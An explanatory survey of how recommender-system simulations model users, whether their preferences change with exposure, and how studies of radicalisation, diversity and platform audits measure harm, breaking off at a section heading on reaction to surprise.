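# Changing user preferences in recommender simulations and the measurement of harm

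## What a recommender simulation contains and what it means for preferences to change

A recommender system is software that chooses a few items, such as videos, news articles, films or products, to show each person from a catalogue too large to search by hand. In a recommender simulation, the person is replaced by a user model, a set of formulas that turns a list of recommended items into choices. The recommender and the user model interact for many rounds, and the researcher measures the results.

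Researchers use simulations because the other ways of testing a recommender have large limitations. An experiment on a live platform is slow and expensive, and if the new recommender is bad, real people get bad recommendations during the test. Old logs are cheaper to use, but they record only people's reactions to what the previous recommender showed them. *RecSim* (Mladenov and Hsu, 2019), Google's account of its simulator of that name, gives the example of MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. MovieLens offers little help in predicting the long-term performance of a recommendation policy (the rule by which a recommender chooses what to show) that differs much from the one behind the data. Simulation has become a common alternative. *Synthetic Data-Based Simulators for Recommender Systems* (Stavinova, Grigorievskiy and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 18 simulators, cites an estimate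 that about 27% of recommender papers at leading conferences from 2017 to 2021 used simulation or synthetic data, or at least discussed them.

In this literature, "preferences" means only the hidden quantities in the user model that determine how much the user values each item. The researcher who writes the user model decides whether these quantities can change during the simulation, and the harm a study finds can depend on that decision.

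### One round, step by step

The simulation stores each item as a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Suppose each vector has two numbers, one for how much the item is about sport and one for how much it is about politics. Item A, a match report, is (1, 0). Item B, an interview with a minister, is (0, 1). The user's preferences are a vector of the same length, u = (1, 0.5). Her score for an item is the inner product of the two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Her score is 1 for the match report and 0.5 for the interview.

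Real simulations use longer vectors, and the entries often have no names. Some simulators draw the entries at random from a chosen distribution. Others extract them from real ratings by matrix factorisation, which searches for the user and item vectors whose products best match those ratings.

*T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021) presents a Python package for such studies and breaks a round into five steps. First, the recommender predicts the user's score for every item. It then shows her a list, generally chosen using those predictions. She responds, typically by clicking on one item. The recommender records her response and updates its internal state. Finally, a measurement module updates the quantities the study tracks, such as the accuracy of the predictions or the diversity of the lists.

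Her response comes from the choice model, the rule that turns preferences and a list into probabilities of choosing each item. The usual one is the logit model. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, use a version in which the probability of picking item v from a list E is

P(v) = exp(u·v) / (c + Σ exp(u·w)), with the sum running over every item w in E.

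The constant c is the weight of clicking on nothing. If c is 1, then for the two items above, the match report has weight exp(1) ≈ 2.72 and the interview exp(0.5) ≈ 1.65, so the denominator is about 5.37. The user clicks on the match report about 51% of the time, on the interview about 31%, and on neither about 19%. If c were zero, she would always click on one of the two, choosing the match report about 62% of the time and the interview about 38%.

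Simulations differ in how a user comes to choose something off the list. In the model of Chee and colleagues, a user who ignores the list makes an organic choice, one that follows no recommendation. She uses the same weights to pick from the whole catalogue, including items the platform would never recommend. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) instead has the user take an item from the list with a fixed probability and otherwise choose organically, however good or bad the list is. The difference matters for harm because, if harmful items are available only off the list, an attractive list keeps the user away from them in the first design but cannot do so in the second.

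The recommender learns from the log of these interactions. The *RecoGym* paper (Rohde, Bonner and colleagues, 2018), which presents a simulator for online advertising, includes a few lines of such a log. User 10 looks at products 104, 52 and 71 on a shop's website and leaves. On another site, she ignores an advertisement for product 42, then clicks one for product 52 and returns to the shop to look at it. The simulation may retrain the recommender on these records after every round or less often. The 2025 framework updates the recommender only at the end of an epoch, a block of many steps.

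### Preferences, behaviour and the recommender's estimate

User 10's log records behaviour, not preferences, and the recommender estimates the preferences from that behaviour. Lucherini and colleagues' software has separate stores for actual preferences, predicted preferences, actual scores and predicted scores. *Position Paper on Simulating Privacy Dynamics in Recommender Systems* (2021) similarly distinguishes the user model from the "observable user model", which contains only the information available to the recommender.

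People easily confuse the three because any one of them can change while another stays the same. Suppose the user with u = (1, 0.5) clicks on the interview three times in a row by chance. A recommender with little other data will raise its estimate of her interest in politics. On a chart, that estimate would look like a shift from sport to politics, even though her preferences had not changed.

Behaviour can also change while preferences stay fixed. If the recommender, acting on its new estimate, drops the match report and shows only the interview, her chance of clicking on the interview rises from 31% to 62%, because the interview now competes only with the option of clicking on nothing. A second user, whose preferences have changed from (1, 0.5) to (0.5, 1) and who still gets both items, clicks on the interview 51% of the time. A researcher who had only the clicks would see politics rising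 in both cases, and rising more for the user whose preferences had not changed. A researcher who also had a log of the lists could tell the two cases apart, but only if the choice model was roughly right.

### Three kinds of drift

Preference drift is any change over time in the user's preferences, represented here by the vector u. To simulate it, the researcher adds an update rule, a formula that computes the user's next preferences from the current ones and the content the user saw or consumed. A simulation without an update rule is a fixed-preference simulation, even if the lists and the recommender's estimates change in every round.

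Induced drift is preference drift that the recommender causes by what it shows. Preferences also drift for reasons unrelated to any recommender. Stavinova and colleagues mention economic crises, political unrest, natural disasters, competitors' actions and the weather as outside events that can change users' behaviour. An update rule can contain both kinds of drift. In a worked example that Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues (2021) built in *RecSim NG*, the successor to Google's first simulator, the user's interests shift in response to the item she just consumed, and random noise shifts them a little further.

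Consumption drift is a change in what the user consumes. It can happen without any change in preferences, as in the example of the user who lost her match reports. Much of the public argument about recommenders concerns consumption drift, in which people watch more and more of something, but the underlying worry is often about induced drift, in which the recommender has made them want it.

In a simulation, researchers can isolate induced drift by running the same user twice with the same starting preferences, random draws and outside events, and changing only the recommendation policy. Any gap between the two final preference vectors is due to the policy, including its indirect effects. In the model of Chee and colleagues, for example, a user's preferences shift towards whatever she picks, including items she found herself. A dull list can therefore lead her to search the wider catalogue,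 where she finds something that changes her preferences. The recommender never showed her that item, but she might not have gone looking if the list had been better, so the comparison counts the change as an effect of the policy. Researchers use simulations in large part because they can't run this comparison on a real person.

### Which simulators let preferences move

In their survey, Stavinova and colleagues name four simulators that model preference drift: RecoGym, RecLab, SIREN and GIDS. RecLab belongs on the list, but the list needs some correction. Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020), who introduce RecLab in *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, observe that past recommendations influence how user preferences change, and Stavinova and colleagues describe the formula RecLab uses to update those preferences. *SIREN*, by Bountouridis, Harambam and colleagues,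 presents a simulator built to study the effects of recommenders on online news. GIDS generates data streams in which the researcher can switch on a shift over time. From the survey's description, this is closer to drift from outside causes than to induced drift.

RecoGym is the doubtful entry. Mladenov and colleagues write that it does not let the researcher configure how a user's state changes. Both descriptions could arise because the click rates in the paper by Rohde and colleagues are indexed by time, so a user can tire of an advertisement after seeing it repeatedly. Her response to that advertisement changes, but what she likes need not.

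The survey's list also leaves out simulators that allow drift. RecSim has a configurable transition model that can change a user's interests or satisfaction after she consumes an item, as the survey itself says in another passage. RecSim NG offers both dynamic states and static ones, which the simulation draws once and then holds constant. T-RECS includes an option to change preferences over time. Several of these tools remain in use. *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) names RecSim NG, SIREN, RecoGym and RecLab among the environments that recommender researchers have tested and used. Because drift is optional in most of these tools, a reader has to check the user model the researchers ran to know whether a particular study includes it. Drift also doesn't make a simulated user realistic by itself, and Mladenov and Hsu say that a high-fidelity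 simulation of all user behaviour is not an explicit goal of RecSim.

### The case for writing the interaction down

Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* that researchers should state mathematically how a system changes its users and how the users change the system. They argue that standard methods leave out half of this. A recommender built on matrix factorisation treats each user's vector as fixed. One that learns by trial and error in a simulator inherits the simulator's simplifications, and it may learn to earn reward by shifting people's preferences.

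What they propose is a "formal interaction model". Each user has an internal state x, which may be her preferences but may also be her patience or her mood. Two functions describe her:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), r(t), w(t)) and y(t) = g(x(t), r(t), w(t)).

Here r is what the recommender shows, y is the user's observed behaviour, and w is a disturbance representing all outside influences. The function f is the update rule, and g serves as the choice model. The recommender has its own state and two functions, and each side's output is the other's input.

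Their illustration is a model of boredom. A user's attention span in the next round is half her present span plus the quality of the video she has just been shown, and her watch time is quality multiplied by attention span. Suppose quality has been 1 for long enough that her attention span and watch time have both settled at 2. The platform then halves the quality, and watch time falls to 1 in the first round. After that her attention span starts to shrink, and watch time falls to 0.75, then 0.625, and eventually 0.5, a quarter of the original. Because her attention span changes, an analyst who measured only the first round would see two thirds of the eventual loss instead of all of it.

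Dean and colleagues see four uses for such models: specifying an interaction fully enough to program it, monitoring real systems, anticipating effects on society, and controlling those effects. Most of the work they reviewed on content recommendation dealt with anticipating and controlling effects. They partly attribute this to a disconnect between people who devise formal models and people who build simulators and recommenders. The uses also place conflicting demands on a model. A simulator needs every function specified, while a model meant for finding what drives a harm should have few parts, and a model meant for monitoring should contain only things that someone can measure.

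A precise formula can still be wrong, as Dean and colleagues acknowledge. For example, no one has shown that attention spans halve between videos. The better argument for stating assumptions formally is that other researchers can then test and refute them. Dean and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Leqi and co-authors, which tested the common assumption that a user's enjoyment of a type of content follows a fixed distribution and found that it did not hold.

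### Four measures of harm

A harm measure is the number that a study reports as harm, and studies that use the word often measure different things.

The most direct measure of harm is consumption of content that someone has labelled harmful. Chee and colleagues use the probability that the user picks a labelled item. In their film experiment, the labels come from IMDB's parental guidelines. Their recommender never shows such an item, so the user can reach one only by organic choice. We can add to the earlier example a harmful item C, unrelated to sport or politics, with vector (0, 0) and therefore weight 1. When the list holds both A and B, the user chooses organically 19% of the time, and 19% of those choices are C, so the harm is about 3.5%. Removing the match report from the list doubles the harm to 7% without changing her preferences.

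Other studies measure whether recommendations push users' opinions towards the ends of a scale or push groups of users apart. The preference vector, or a single number, represents each user's opinion. This approach doesn't require labelled items, but the researcher has to decide what counts as extreme.

A third measure is the distance between the preferences a user ends up with and those she would otherwise have had. It fits the argument, which Chee and colleagues attribute to Carroll and co-authors and to Ashton and Franklin, that recommendations which shift preferences may amount to manipulation. To use this measure, the researcher must choose a baseline for comparison, such as no recommender, a random one, or last year's. Each baseline can give a different number, and a shift the user would welcome counts the same as one she would hate unless the researcher adds a way to tell them apart.

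The remaining measure is overuse against the user's own interest. Dean and colleagues describe a model by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) in which an impulsive process and a deliberate one govern what a person consumes, so she can stay on a platform longer than she intended and regret it. Clicks and watch time then no longer show what is good for her, so the researcher has to add a separate account of her interest to the user model.

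Researchers disagree on measures even within a single topic. Lucherini and colleagues reviewed earlier simulations of recommenders and other online systems and found that every study used its own metrics, and that each study of filter bubbles (the narrowing of what a person sees to more of the same) defined the term differently. The choice of measure also determines whether some harms can appear in the results. In a simulation with fixed preferences, the distance between a user's preferences and those the user would otherwise have had is zero under every policy.

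## What simulations with fixed preferences can and cannot measure

Even with fixed preferences, consumption drift can build up over many rounds, because each round's clicks shape the next list. Suppose the user from the earlier example, who scores sport at 1 and politics at 0.5, starts with a long list that is half sport and half politics. The recommender then gives each topic the same share of each new list as it had of her clicks on the previous one.

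In the logit model, a gap of 0.5 gives each sport item e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times the weight of each politics item, so 62% of her clicks on the first list go to sport. The second list is then 62% sport. She still favours each sport item by the same factor, so sport now gets 73% of her clicks. The share reaches 82% in the third round, 92% in the fifth and over 99% in the tenth. Her preferences are still (1, 0.5), and if she were shown the original list again, 62% of her clicks would go to sport.

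Consumption can also move towards harmful content in this way if the user sometimes follows suggestions regardless of her own taste. Suppose half of the items in a list are harmful, and the user picks a harmful one only 12% of the time when she chooses by preference. If she instead picks at random on half of her visits, her harmful consumption rises to 31%. If the recommender then built the next list only from her own clicks, 31% of that list would be harmful, and so would 18% of what she consumed from it. The harmful share stays high only if the recommender keeps adding harmful items from another source, usually the clicks of similar users.

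### Test users who want nothing

Both the user and the recommender shape what a user consumes, so researchers need a way to separate their effects. An early, simple method is to simulate users with no preferences. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (Yao, Halpern et al., 2020) does this with users who always choose the top item, choose uniformly at random from the list, or choose higher-ranked items more often. If these users' consumption changes, their tastes can't be the reason.

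They mainly asked whether recommenders push people towards popular items. They trained a matrix-factorisation recommender on about a million MovieLens ratings and continued each of 6,040 users' histories for 150 steps, with the simulated user picking at random from each list of recommendations. The first film picked was notably more popular than those in the user's history, the bias earlier one-step studies had reported. But popularity then fell over the rest of the run for almost every user. Part of that fall may be mechanical, because the recommender could not repeat a film and the catalogue held only 3,952, so the popular ones would start to run out.

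That explanation does not work for their other test, on a large production recommender with millions of items. Each user started with one random item, on average at the 50th percentile of popularity. The first recommendation was about 33 percentile points more popular. After 50 steps the average was at the 83rd percentile, and the starting item's popularity made little difference. The average trend after the first step was slightly downward, though 41% of the runs trended upward.

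Yao and colleagues then gave their users a taste for popular items, or an aversion to them, and ran the system again. Users with a strong taste for popular items soon got the most popular ones, while users with a strong aversion drifted only to items of middling popularity. The system therefore responded only partly to what users wanted.

Yao and colleagues deliberately use these simple, unrealistic users to probe what a system might do in unusual cases. They consider a realistic user model at least as hard to build as a good recommender. Their approach seems right for this purpose, because a user who picks at random is useful for measuring a recommender even though it models a person poorly.

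### Resistance, inertia and randomness

In *Algorithmic Drift*, Coppolillo, Mungari and colleagues (2024) simulate users who act partly on their own preferences and partly by blindly following recommendations, in proportions the researcher sets. They study what they call the drift of user preferences, so it matters what changes in their simulation.

Three numbers describe how a user behaves. Resistance, γ, is the probability that she ignores the list and picks from the whole catalogue. When she does so, she picks at random with probability η, the randomness, and otherwise by her own preferences. If she uses the list, she picks according to the recommender's scores with probability δ, the inertia, and otherwise by her own preferences. The probability that she picks item i is therefore

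P(i) = γ[η/|I| + (1 − η)P_own(i)] + (1 − γ)[δP_rec(i) + (1 − δ)P_own(i)],

where |I| is the size of the catalogue and the second bracket is zero for items off the list. In the main comparison γ is 0.1 and δ is 0.5. That makes 10% of her choices organic, while she makes 45% from the list by the recommender's scores and 45% from the list by her own taste.

P_own depends on the distance between the user's vector and a noisy version of the item's vector. The printed formula gives the most weight to the items farthest from the user. This is presumably an error, since the text describes the user as following her natural preferences.

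The experiment has 2,000 synthetic users, and half of the items are labelled "harmful". Non-radicalised users have at most 20% harmful items in their starting history, radicalised users have at least 80%, and semi-radicalised users fall in between. Coppolillo and colleagues train the recommender, a neural network called RecVAE, once on the starting histories. Each user then takes 100 steps. After each step, the simulation adds the chosen item to the user's history, and the recommender uses the updated history to make the next list, without retraining. The simulation runs these 100 steps 50 times for each user, starting from the original history each time, to show the many paths a user might take.

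The simpler of their two metrics is Delta Target Consumption (DTC), the change in the harmful share of a user's history:

DTC = |H ∩ (S ∪ D)| / |S ∪ D| − |H ∩ D| / |D|,

where D is her starting history, S the items she consumes in the simulation and H the set of harmful items. Suppose she starts with 20 items, 2 of them harmful, and then consumes 100 more, 30 of them harmful. Her harmful share goes from 10% to 32 out of 120, or 26.7%, so DTC is 16.7 points. Because the old history stays in the sum, the same behaviour counts for less in someone with a long past. With 200 starting items, 20 of them harmful, DTC would be only 6.7 points.

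The other metric, the Algorithmic Drift Score (ADS), uses the order of her choices. The simulation counts how often she moves from each item to each other item and turns the counts into a network of transition probabilities. Pr(h|n) is the probability that a random walk on this network ends on a harmful item if it starts on a neutral one, and the other terms follow the same pattern:

ADS = Pr(h|h)·Pr(h|n) − Pr(n|n)·Pr(n|h).

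Every walk ends on either a harmful or a neutral item, so the formula reduces to Pr(h|h) + Pr(h|n) − 1. If 30% of walks from harmful items and 10% of walks from neutral items end on harmful items, the score is −0.6.

This simpler form shows that ADS measures the level of harmful consumption, not a change in it. A value of zero means that the user's preferences have not changed only for DTC, although Coppolillo and colleagues write that it means this for both metrics. A user who ends on harmful items 5% of the time, wherever she starts, has an ADS of −0.9 even if her consumption has never changed. ADS gives evidence of drift only when compared with a baseline, which Coppolillo and colleagues supply with an "organic" run in which the same users choose without a recommender.

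Against that baseline, the effect depended heavily on the proportion of semi-radicalised users. When they made up 90% of the population, the recommender moved users well away from where the organic runs left them. The effect was smaller at 60% and almost absent at a third. Semi-radicalised users share some items with non-radicalised users and some with radicalised users, so a recommender that learns from similar users carries items between the two groups. As the proportion of semi-radicalised users grew, both groups moved further from their starting points. Radicalised users moved towards neutral content, so the mechanism that counts as harm for non-radicalised users would count as a benefit for them.

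The departure was also larger at lower resistance and higher inertia. Raising randomness (η) from 0.01 to 0.1 changed DTC slightly and did not change ADS. This is weak evidence that random choices are harmless, because users choose at random only when they are ignoring the list. With γ at 0.1, one choice in a hundred is random even at the highest η.

The user's preference vector never changes during the simulation. It has no time index in the formulas, and the published algorithm updates only her history and the transition counts. The "preference drift" that Coppolillo and colleagues report is therefore drift in consumption. It is largest with no resistance and full inertia. In those settings, every term containing P_own disappears from the formula, so the user's preferences have no influence on any choice she makes during the run.

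Their experiment still measures how far a recommender will lead a user who follows it, given who else is on the platform. A platform could reasonably want to know that before launch. But the experiment can't measure whether the user would come to like what she found there.

### Following the list or choosing from it

The conclusion about harmful content can reverse depending on how much the user follows recommendations and how much she chooses for herself. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) starts from two sets of findings about YouTube that seem to conflict. Automated accounts that blindly follow recommendations get increasingly partisan or conspiratorial videos, but logs from real people suggest that recommendations are not the main route to such content.

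Horta Ribeiro and colleagues model 600 users on a line from left to right and 600 items in five topics, from Far Left to Far Right. Each user assigns a fixed utility to every item, and the more extreme a topic is, the fewer users value it. The recommender offers 20 items at a time, based on what the ten most similar users have consumed. After filling the system with data, the researchers add users who pick from the list at random and users who pick in proportion to utility.

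When users picked items at random, the extreme topics' share of recommendations grew regardless of which topic the users started with. For users who began with one Far Right item, the Far Right share rose from about 13% at the first step to about 17% at the twentieth. When users picked by utility, the share of extreme items never exceeded what those users would have picked from the whole catalogue without the recommender. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues call a topic "amplified" if its share is above that baseline and "deamplified" if it is below, and on average the recommender deamplified both extremes.

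Both sets of findings can therefore be true of one system. The recommender leads to extreme content if users follow its recommendations without choosing among them, but most users avoid that content because they don't value it. In the model, this happens because the extreme topics are niche, not because of their ideology. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say the same could happen with another niche topic, such as Japanese carpentry.

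They ran one set of parameters and fairly describe the result as something like an existence proof. The model explains how the paradox could arise but doesn't establish that it arises this way on YouTube. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) offers some support from real data, using a single round of 100 recommendations. On film data with content warnings, a recommender that showed everyone the most popular films amplified warned-about content the most, while the personalised one recommended fewer such films than the user's own history contained. On another dataset, random recommendations amplified such content the most, and a personalised method again amplified it the least. However, these are counts of recommendations, with no later rounds in which users' tastes or the recommendations could change in response.

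### Diversity, and a user model that does not stay fixed

Studies of diversity use the same kind of loop to measure a different harm, the narrowing of what people consume. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) simulates 2,191 Amazon customers buying from 1,561 product categories over 24 months. It varies the adoption rate from 0 to 1, where the adoption rate is the probability that a customer takes an item from the recommender's list. It retrains the recommender every month and averages results over three runs.

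The study measures diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if purchases are spread evenly over items and approaches 1 if a few items account for nearly all of them. Between no adoption and full adoption, the average customer's Gini fell by 11% to 35%, depending on the recommender, so individual purchases became more even. Across all customers together, purchases mostly became more concentrated, and diversity fell by up to 28%. Whether customers became more alike depended heavily on the recommender. The average overlap between two customers' purchases rose by up to 110% with LightGCN but fell by up to 33% with NeuMF, the most accurate recommender tested.

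In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (2026), Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues extended the design to music and revised their interpretation. They simulated 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 listeners on the music service Last.fm, with eight recommenders and five runs of each set-up. At the end of the 24 months, individual consumption was again more even at higher adoption rates, slightly on Amazon and sharply on Last.fm. Collective concentration rose most with the SpectralCF recommender on Amazon, from a Gini of 0.71 at no adoption to 0.95 at full adoption. But when they tracked each adoption rate over time, individual diversity fell steadily in every case, and they conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity is illusory.

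"Illusory" seems too strong. Diversity also fell over time at an adoption rate of zero, where no one took anything from the recommender's list, so the recommender can't be the general cause of the fall. Isolating the recommender's effect requires comparing runs that differ only in adoption. In that comparison, users who followed the recommender ended up with more even, and so more diverse, consumption than those who did not, though it was still less diverse than at the start.

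Evenness is also a narrow measure of diversity. The individual Gini covers only items the person has consumed, so someone who plays only two artists, equally often, scores as perfectly diverse. Barlacchi and colleagues note that for SpectralCF on Last.fm, the improvement in evenness came from listeners redistributing their plays among artists they already knew.

What, then, narrows consumption when nobody follows the recommender? The likely answer is in the user model. When users choose for themselves in these two studies, they pick from a candidate set that is 40% globally popular items, 40% their own most frequent past choices and 20% unfamiliar items. The utility of item i to user u is

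V = c_u + G_u·log(1 + s_i) + λ/(1 + s_i) + noise.

Here c_u is the user's average number of interactions, G_u is her Gini coefficient, s_i is the item's total popularity and λ sets a bonus for rare items. Since c_u is the same for every item, it doesn't affect which one she picks. The rest of the formula doesn't include the item's content or this user's taste for that kind of item. A user whose consumption grows more concentrated gets a higher G_u, which makes her favour popular items more, and her past favourites keep returning in the candidate set. These two effects could narrow her consumption even without a recommender.

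Both studies also refit this user model during the run. Whenever the algorithm retrains the recommender, it also updates the user's choice model from the simulated history, which includes purchases that came from recommendations. A recommendation accepted in March can therefore change what the user picks unaided in June. This refitting is an update rule by the definition used here, although Barlacchi and colleagues describe the user's score as her intrinsic preference and do not present the refitting as preference change. So neither study is strictly a fixed-preference simulation. Their comparisons across adoption rates combine the effect of different lists with the effect of the changes those lists make to the user model. Separating the two requires another run in which the user model keeps its initial state.

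### Scripted accounts on real platforms

Researchers can apply the fixed-preference design to a live platform by replacing the simulated recommender with the real one. They create accounts, often called sock puppets, give each a script that decides what to watch and like, and record what the platform shows. The script serves as the user model, and the preferences written into it stay the same however much the account watches.

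Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 such accounts, with US connections, in September 2025 and January 2026. Each account had an interest in one of four topics (the flat-earth theory, vaccines, climate change or US politics). Four accounts followed both sides of US politics, and the rest had a stance for or against their topic. Each account first searched for and watched 25 videos that matched its profile, then spent about an hour a day on TikTok's main feed for up to 15 days. A language model, GPT-4.1, judged whether each video matched. The account watched, liked and bookmarked those that did and skipped the rest after a second or two. The accounts that followed a single stance also watched cooking videos as a neutral comparison.

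Pecher and colleagues use "drift" to mean a change in the feed. Among accounts that began with both cooking and a polarising topic, videos matching either interest soon made up about 70% of what TikTok showed, and nearly all of them were about cooking. Among accounts that began with the polarising topic alone, the number of matching videos depended on the topic. Over the whole period, the eight climate change accounts saw a total of 6 videos on their topic, the vaccine accounts 126, the flat-earth accounts 735 and the US politics accounts 5,117. After the first day, politics stayed at roughly 60% to 80% of the political accounts' feeds.

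Pecher and colleagues interpret the near-disappearance of climate and vaccine videos as a neutralising effect. They note that popularity alone doesn't explain it, since vaccine hashtags are about as popular as those on US politics. But the script probably contributed, because these accounts also watched and liked every cooking video they were shown, which gave TikTok a steady signal of interest in cooking. An account that skipped the cooking videos might have kept more of its original topic or received something else.

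The political accounts mostly got videos that matched their stance, whichever side they were on. The four accounts that watched both sides got mainly videos opposing the right, and the share of these videos grew slightly over time. Earlier audits had reported a push towards right-leaning content. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States during the test may partly explain their results.

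It is hard to know whether such disagreements reflect a change in TikTok, its content or the method. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Skurla and colleagues (2025) spent about nine person-months trying to repeat two earlier audits, by Boeker and Urman and by Vombatkere and co-authors. One team's code was no longer accessible, and the other's lacked essential parts. TikTok had changed its page structure and was showing many more live streams and advertisements. It banned five of the new accounts towards the end of the test and 15 more afterwards.

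In the earlier audits, following a creator had the strongest effect on the feed, but in early 2025, watching a video for longer had a stronger effect. The feeds of two accounts that behaved identically were only about 10% similar by hashtag, compared with 35% in the study by Boeker and Urman. Any audit of this kind has to distinguish the effect it is measuring from the differences that appear even between accounts that behave identically.

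When Mosnar and colleagues requested the accounts' data from TikTok under European privacy law, they found the watch history nearly complete but most of the likes and follows missing. Data from ordinary accounts that used only the website had the same gaps. If TikTok never registered the follows, that would explain why following had little effect, and the apparent change since the earlier audits may partly be an artefact. The 2026 audit also used the website, so its likes and bookmarks may not have counted either. An audit is meant to test how a platform responds to a known user, but here the researchers could not be sure which of the user's actions TikTok had received.

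### Real histories and counterfactual bots

A scripted account may also behave unlike any real user. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, address this by using real people's viewing histories as scripts. They chose 125 histories of 120 videos each from a panel of 87,988 US desktop users. They oversampled heavy viewers of far-right content because the far-right group made up only 1.12% of the available histories.

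For each history, four bots logged in and watched the same first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about each of them. One bot then watched the real person's next 60 videos. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person, and the gap was widest for the most partisan viewers. There was no sign that the gap grew or shrank during the session.

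In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched abruptly to moderate news. Far-right videos almost entirely disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos of the switch, whether the bot had previously watched 30 or 120 far-right videos. The homepage took longer to change, especially after the longer history. The fixed-preference design is best suited to measuring how fast a system responds to a change in the user's apparent taste, because the researcher decides exactly when that change happens.

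Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences, and recommendations have, if anything, a moderating effect. Their evidence supports the moderating effect better than the claim about preferences. They define a user's preference as the gap between what the person watched and what a bot would have watched by following recommendations. But some of the videos the person watched may also have come from YouTube's recommendations. More importantly, the person may have been using YouTube for years. If earlier recommendations gave them a taste for partisan channels, that taste would now appear in their history, and the comparison would attribute it to the user rather than to the recommendations.

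Experiments with bots can't detect whether recommendations change a user's preferences, because a bot has no preferences that watching 60 videos from the sidebar could change. These experiments are better than logs for measuring how a system responds to a given user, but they assume that the system did not help shape that user's preferences.

The assumption of fixed preferences also affects how Horta Ribeiro and colleagues define amplification in their model. Suppose a user left to herself would at first pick far-right videos 5% of the time. After a year of recommendations, she would pick them 20% of the time, and they make up 15% of what she watches. The recommender deamplifies far-right content relative to her present taste, but her consumption is three times what it would have been with her taste a year ago. With fixed utilities, the two benchmarks are always equal, so this case cannot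 arise. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues mention models in which the recommender shapes preferences as a possible extension.

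## Rules that make simulated preferences move with exposure

A researcher adds an update rule so that a simulated user can come to like what she finds. Almost any formula that turns old preferences into new ones will run, so a working simulation is not evidence for its rule. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) proposes starting from an effect that psychologists have measured. The researcher writes the effect as a formula, simulates it to get predictions, and compares them with data from a real recommender. Curmei and colleagues formulate and simulate three effects but don't compare the predictions with such data, so their rules are better motivated than most but no better tested.

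In the formulas below, u(t) is the user's preference vector in round t, v is the item's vector, and γ is the step size, a number between 0 and 1. The user's score for the item is still the inner product u·v.

### Attraction to shown content

The simplest rule moves the user part of the way towards whatever she sees:

u(t+1) = u(t) + γ(v − u(t)).

With γ = 0.1 she covers a tenth of the distance to the item, whether or not she liked it.

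The psychological basis for these rules is the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. Curmei and colleagues introduce it with a 1968 class at Oregon State University that one person attended inside a black bag. The other students were hostile at first but later became friendly. A 1989 review covers about 200 studies of the effect, but much of this research uses meaningless stimuli, such as Japanese characters for people who can't read Japanese. This controls for earlier exposure, but we learn little about films or news from it.

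The experiment closest to a recommender setting is by Hekkert and co-authors, who used pictures of invented products, such as a smoke filter, in various proportions. Each additional exposure raised the attractiveness rating by 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, but by only 0.03 points when the presentation drew attention to the product's unfamiliarity. A steady gain of 0.2 would take someone from the bottom of the scale to the top in 30 exposures, so the gains must shrink at some point. They do under the rule, because the steps get smaller as the user approaches the item. If someone starts 3 points below the level that endless exposure would produce, a first gain of 0.2 corresponds to a γ of about 0.07, and a first gain of 0.03 to a γ of 0.01. Curmei and colleagues mostly simulate γ = 0.1.

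The formula also has consequences that the experiments don't support. When our user with u = (1, 0.5) sees the match report, (1, 0), her preferences become (1, 0.45). Her taste for sport hasn't changed, but she now likes politics less, although she saw nothing about it. If she had started at (2, 0), the match report would have moved her to (1.9, 0) and lowered her score for it from 2 to 1.9. This happens because the rule moves her preferences towards the item's position, which doesn't always make her like the item more.

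Where a simulated user's preferences end up depends on the recommendation policy. Curmei and colleagues simulated a catalogue of 1,000 items, each represented by a two-dimensional vector, with the vectors scattered around zero. A greedy policy, which always shows the item with the highest predicted score, kept repeating one item, and the user's preferences converged to that item's vector. Under random recommendations, preferences hovered around zero, the centre of the catalogue. A softmax policy, which picks at random but favours high scores, kept preferences moving among the items. The more strongly it favoured high scores, the further from zero preferences stayed and the more slowly they moved. A recommender given the true preferences produced the same patterns, so estimation errors were not the main cause. Curmei and colleagues also built a policy designed to move preferences, and it beat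 softmax on both engagement and diversity.

### Rotation towards the chosen item

In T-RECS, the Python package by Lucherini and colleagues, the standard option for changing preferences rotates the user's vector towards the item she has chosen. The technique, spherical linear interpolation, comes from computer animation. For two vectors of equal length with an angle θ between them, it gives

u(t+1) = [sin((1 − γ)θ)·u(t) + sin(γθ)·v] / sin θ.

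Each choice shrinks the angle between the user's vector and the chosen item's vector by the fraction γ. Our user's vector points about 26.6 degrees away from pure sport. With γ = 0.1, choosing the match report turns it 2.7 degrees towards sport. Its length stays the same, so the new vector is about (1.02, 0.45).

Rotation gives a result close to that of attraction, but the two rules differ over many rounds. Random recommendations shrink a user's vector under attraction, and in the logit model a shorter vector means weaker likes and dislikes, so her choices become more random. Rotation never changes the vector's length, so she can swap sport for politics but can't become more or less interested in everything at once. Lucherini and colleagues cite no psychological effect to support rotation in particular. They argue only that users' interests change and that researchers need some way to model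 this, and they let researchers substitute their own drift function.

### Reaction to surprise

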